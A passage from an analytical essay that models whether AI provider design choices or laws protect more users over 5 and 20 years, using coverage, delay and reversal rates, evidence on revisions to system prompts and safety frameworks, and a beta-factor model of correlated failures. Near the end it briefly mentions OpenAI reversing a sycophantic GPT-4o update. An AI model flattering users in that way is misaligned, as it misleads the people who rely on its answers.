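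expected years in force = (1 − *e*<sup>−λ(*T* − *t*)</sup>) / λ

At a rate of 0.4, a measure has about a one-in-three chance of ending within a year and lasts 2.5 years on average. At 0.05, the chance is about one in twenty and the average is 20 years.

| Input | Design choice | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's users | 0.5 (the provider's users) | 0.1 (users in the jurisdiction) |
| Share of those users actually reached | 0.9 | 0.6 (compliance) |
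| Cut in harm for those reached | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Delay, *t* | 0.1 years | 3 years |
| Rate of reversal, λ | 0.4 | 0.05 |

The design choice covers 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of the world's users. Calculating the law's coverage takes another step, because some providers also apply a rule outside the jurisdiction that made it, which is known as the Brussels effect. Suppose they extend it to a share σ = 0.2 of users elsewhere, with the same rate of compliance. The law then covers 0.6 × (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.168 of the world's users. Nearly two-thirds of them live outside the jurisdiction, so even a modest Brussels effect adds more to the law's coverage here than its own territory does.

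### Results over 5 and 20 years

Over five years, the two benefits are:

design: 0.45 × 0.6 × (1 − *e*<sup>−0.4 × 4.9</sup>) / 0.4 = 0.27 × 2.15 ≈ 0.58

law: 0.168 × 0.6 × (1 − *e*<sup>−0.05 × 2</sup>) / 0.05 = 0.1008 × 1.90 ≈ 0.19

The design choice therefore does as much good as removing the harm worldwide for about seven months, and the law as much as removing it for just over two. Over 20 years the order changes:

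design: 0.27 × 2.50 ≈ 0.67

law: 0.1008 × 11.45 ≈ 1.15

The extra 15 years add little to the design choice's total, because the provider has probably reversed it by then. The law's total passes the design choice's after about 11 years.

Over five years, the law is in force for almost as long as the design choice (1.90 years against 2.15), despite its late start. It falls behind because it covers fewer people. To draw level, providers would have to extend it to a much larger share of users elsewhere:

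0.6 × (0.1 + 0.9σ) × 0.6 × 1.90 = 0.58, which gives σ ≈ 0.83

To break even, the law would need to change products for more than 80% of users outside its jurisdiction. Over 20 years, the break-even share is only about 7%.

### Which inputs have evidence behind them?

Both user shares have some basis in data, but they are generous. Half the world's users is a larger share than ChatGPT appears to have in the United States. The EU has about 5.5% of the world's people, or roughly 8% of its AI users if Europeans adopt AI at the average rate Microsoft gives for the Global North. New York has well under 1%.

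The cut of 0.6 is a guess. OpenAI has reported larger reductions in bad replies, but nobody has measured the reduction in harm across a population. Because both levers use the same cut, a different value would change the size of the results but not which lever comes out ahead. In practice, the law and the default might have different cuts, for instance if the law required only a warning label.

Delays are easier to check than the values for compliance and σ, which are guesses. The delay is days for a model update, about two months from signing for New York's law, and more than five years for the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

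Rates of reversal matter most over long periods, and the evidence on how often design choices are reversed is indirect. Some defaults have been short-lived. GPT-5 launched in August 2025 with a feature that sent difficult questions to a slower reasoning model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that OpenAI dropped the feature that December for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan, and dev.ua's *OpenAI is removing the automatic model selection system in ChatGPT* notes that this was four months after its introduction.

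Users sometimes force a reversal. When GPT-5 arrived, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice, but after complaints it restored the older model for paying users within days (Simon Willison, 2025). Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that when OpenAI changed the default model again in May 2026, it let paying users keep the previous one for three months. Free users got neither option. These cases made the news because something changed, so they probably make design choices look less stable than they are.

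System prompts give a more regular record. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared successive prompts from an archive that Anthropic published between July 2024 and May 2026. On average, Anthropic added or removed 1,319 words between consecutive Sonnet releases and 1,424 between consecutive Opus releases. Five recent prompts averaged about 3,100 words, so these were substantial rewrites. But a new prompt can express an old rule in different words, and each replaced word counts twice, once as removed and once as added.

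*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to users with delusions, warns that the behavior researchers test one day can differ dramatically from what users get the next, even when the model, product and version appear to be the same. A protection could therefore disappear even if the written rule behind it stayed the same.

The closest data to a reversal rate come from AI developers' safety frameworks, which state how the developers will test for and respond to catastrophic risks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 536 commitments by seven developers through twelve revisions. The developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them (43%) at the next revision traced. That corresponds to a λ of about 0.56 if revisions come a year apart, or about 0.28 if they come two years apart. The assumed 0.4 lies between these values.

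However, the formula treats every reversal as the end of the measure, even though a weakened commitment may still do some good. Developers removed only 31 of 361 commitments outright in the eight revisions for which they published some account of their changes. If only outright removals counted and revisions came a year apart, λ would be about 0.09, and the average commitment would last 11 years instead of 2.5.

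Zhu's figures have other limits. Language models helped with the first round of coding and carried out the reliability checks, and no other person coded the commitments independently. The commitments concern catastrophic risks, so they may be more or less stable than a rule about flattery. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that a company may change its public text without changing its practice, or the reverse.

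Outsiders may not notice when a protection weakens, and users can hardly object to a change they don't know about. By Zhu's stricter standard, developers' own accounts failed to identify 64% of the significant changes, including 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings.

Laws have a longer record. The political scientists Christopher Berry and William Howell studied all 2,059 US federal programs established between 1971 and 2003. According to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, a program had a 4% to 5% chance each year of changing or ending during its first decade, but only a 1% chance of ending outright. The assumed rate of 0.05 therefore fits if it counts laws that legislators alter as well as those they abolish. Older programs were safer, partly because interest groups and agencies had had time to build up around them.

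Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* likewise finds that Congress is most likely to repeal a law within ten years of passing it. A constant λ therefore makes old laws look more fragile than they are. But legislators can weaken a law without repealing it, by amending it or withholding its funding. In 2017, Republicans in Congress failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, but cut its penalty for being uninsured to zero.

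State policies appear to last even longer. Freitas-Groff's *How long do policy changes matter* compares US state policies that narrowly passed in referendums since 1900 with others that narrowly failed. Passing a policy made it more likely to be in force later, and this effect took about 50 years to halve, equivalent to a λ of about 0.014.

AI laws may not last as long as these, because technology can make a rule obsolete while it is still in force. A ban written for chatbots in 2026 might do little about whatever has replaced them by 2036. Legislators can also postpone a rule, as the EU did with the AI Act's high-risk rules. The table below shows the effect of changing some of the inputs.

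| Inputs | Design, 5 years | Law, 5 years | Design, 20 years | Law, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| Law starts after 5 years instead of 3 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| No provider extends the law elsewhere (σ = 0) | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Law becomes obsolete sooner (its λ = 0.2) | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Only outright removal counts (λ = 0.09 for design, 0.01 for law) | 1.07 | 0.20 | 2.50 | 1.58 |

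Over five years, design leads in every row. Law's lead over 20 years is much less secure. A longer delay hardly affects it, but it disappears if the rule never spreads, if the law's λ exceeds about 0.13, or if design choices last much longer than 2.5 years. In the last row, which compares outright removals on both sides, design leads because its wider coverage outweighs the fact that laws are much harder to abolish.

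### One decision-maker or ten

These totals are averages, so they don't show whether people lose protection a few at a time or all at once. Suppose one decision-maker, such as a very large provider, protects half of the world's users in one scenario, and ten decision-makers protect 5% each in another. Each decision-maker has a 10% chance of failing in a given year, perhaps because of a faulty update, and a failure leaves all its users unprotected for that year.

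The expected loss is 5% of the world's users with either one decision-maker (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05) or ten (10 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.05). But the chance that all the protection fails in the same year is 0.1 with one decision-maker and 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion, with ten that fail independently.

Separate providers or governments rarely fail independently. Engineers who assess nuclear plants often allow for this with the beta-factor method, which assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures have a cause shared by the whole group and the rest happen separately. If β is 0.2, the yearly failure chance of 0.1 splits into 0.02 for shared failures and 0.08 for separate ones. If the shared cause occurs, all ten decision-makers fail together. The chance that all ten fail separately in the same year is only about one in a hundred billion, so the total chance of all ten failing stays at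 about 0.02.

| | One decision-maker | Ten, independent | Ten, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of the world's users losing protection | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that all protection fails in the same year | 0.1 | 10<sup>−10</sup> | about 0.02 |
| Chance that at least one decision-maker fails | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

Having ten decision-makers instead of one thus replaces a rare large failure with frequent small ones. Even with shared causes of failure, ten are one-fifth as likely as one to lose all the protection at once. With three decision-makers and the same β, the chance of total failure is already about 0.021, so adding more barely lowers it unless they also become less alike.

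The failure rate and β are both guesses. If β were 0.56, the correlation Hossain and colleagues found between leading models' errors, the chance of total failure would be about 0.056. But a wrong answer on a test is different from a year without protection, so the true β could be lower or higher. The method also assumes that a shared cause disables everyone, but a flaw in common training data might affect only seven providers out of ten. Governments would raise β in much the same way by copying each other's laws.

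Equal expected losses are equally bad only if harm rises in proportion to the number of people affected. Harm could rise faster, for instance because nobody has a working product for comparison when a fault affects everyone. If harm grew with the square of the share of users affected, a single decision-maker would cause about five times as much expected harm as ten independent ones, and about three times as much as ten with a β of 0.2.

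### What the calculation leaves out

The benefit formula leaves out remedies that only a law can provide, such as taxes on AI profits. Counting them would raise the law's total by an unknown amount but would not change the design choice's total.

The formula also gives each measure credit for protection that might have come anyway. In Freitas-Groff's data, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force after 100 years, but so were just under 40% of those that narrowly failed, because voters or legislators adopted them later. Cutting the law's 20-year benefit by 40% would lower it from 1.15 to 0.69, almost the same as the design choice's 0.67. But the design choice's benefit should be reduced too, since a competitor's example or bad publicity might have led the provider to make the same choice anyway. Freitas-Groff had no comparable estimates for corporate policies.

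Either lever can also increase harm, which would make the cut in harm negative. Wide coverage would then spread the damage, and a low λ would prolong it. The formula also counts every reversal as a loss, even a beneficial one such as OpenAI's quick reversal of its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

The largest omission may be how each lever affects the other. The share σ captures how laws change products abroad, but a law, or even the threat of one, could also discourage a provider from dropping a safeguard. If that halved the design choice's λ to 0.2, its 20-year benefit would nearly double, from 0.67 to 1.32, and much of that benefit would be due to the law. A successful default could show legislators that a rule is practical, or it could lead them to think they no longer need one, which would leave users with neither protection if the provider then dropped the default.
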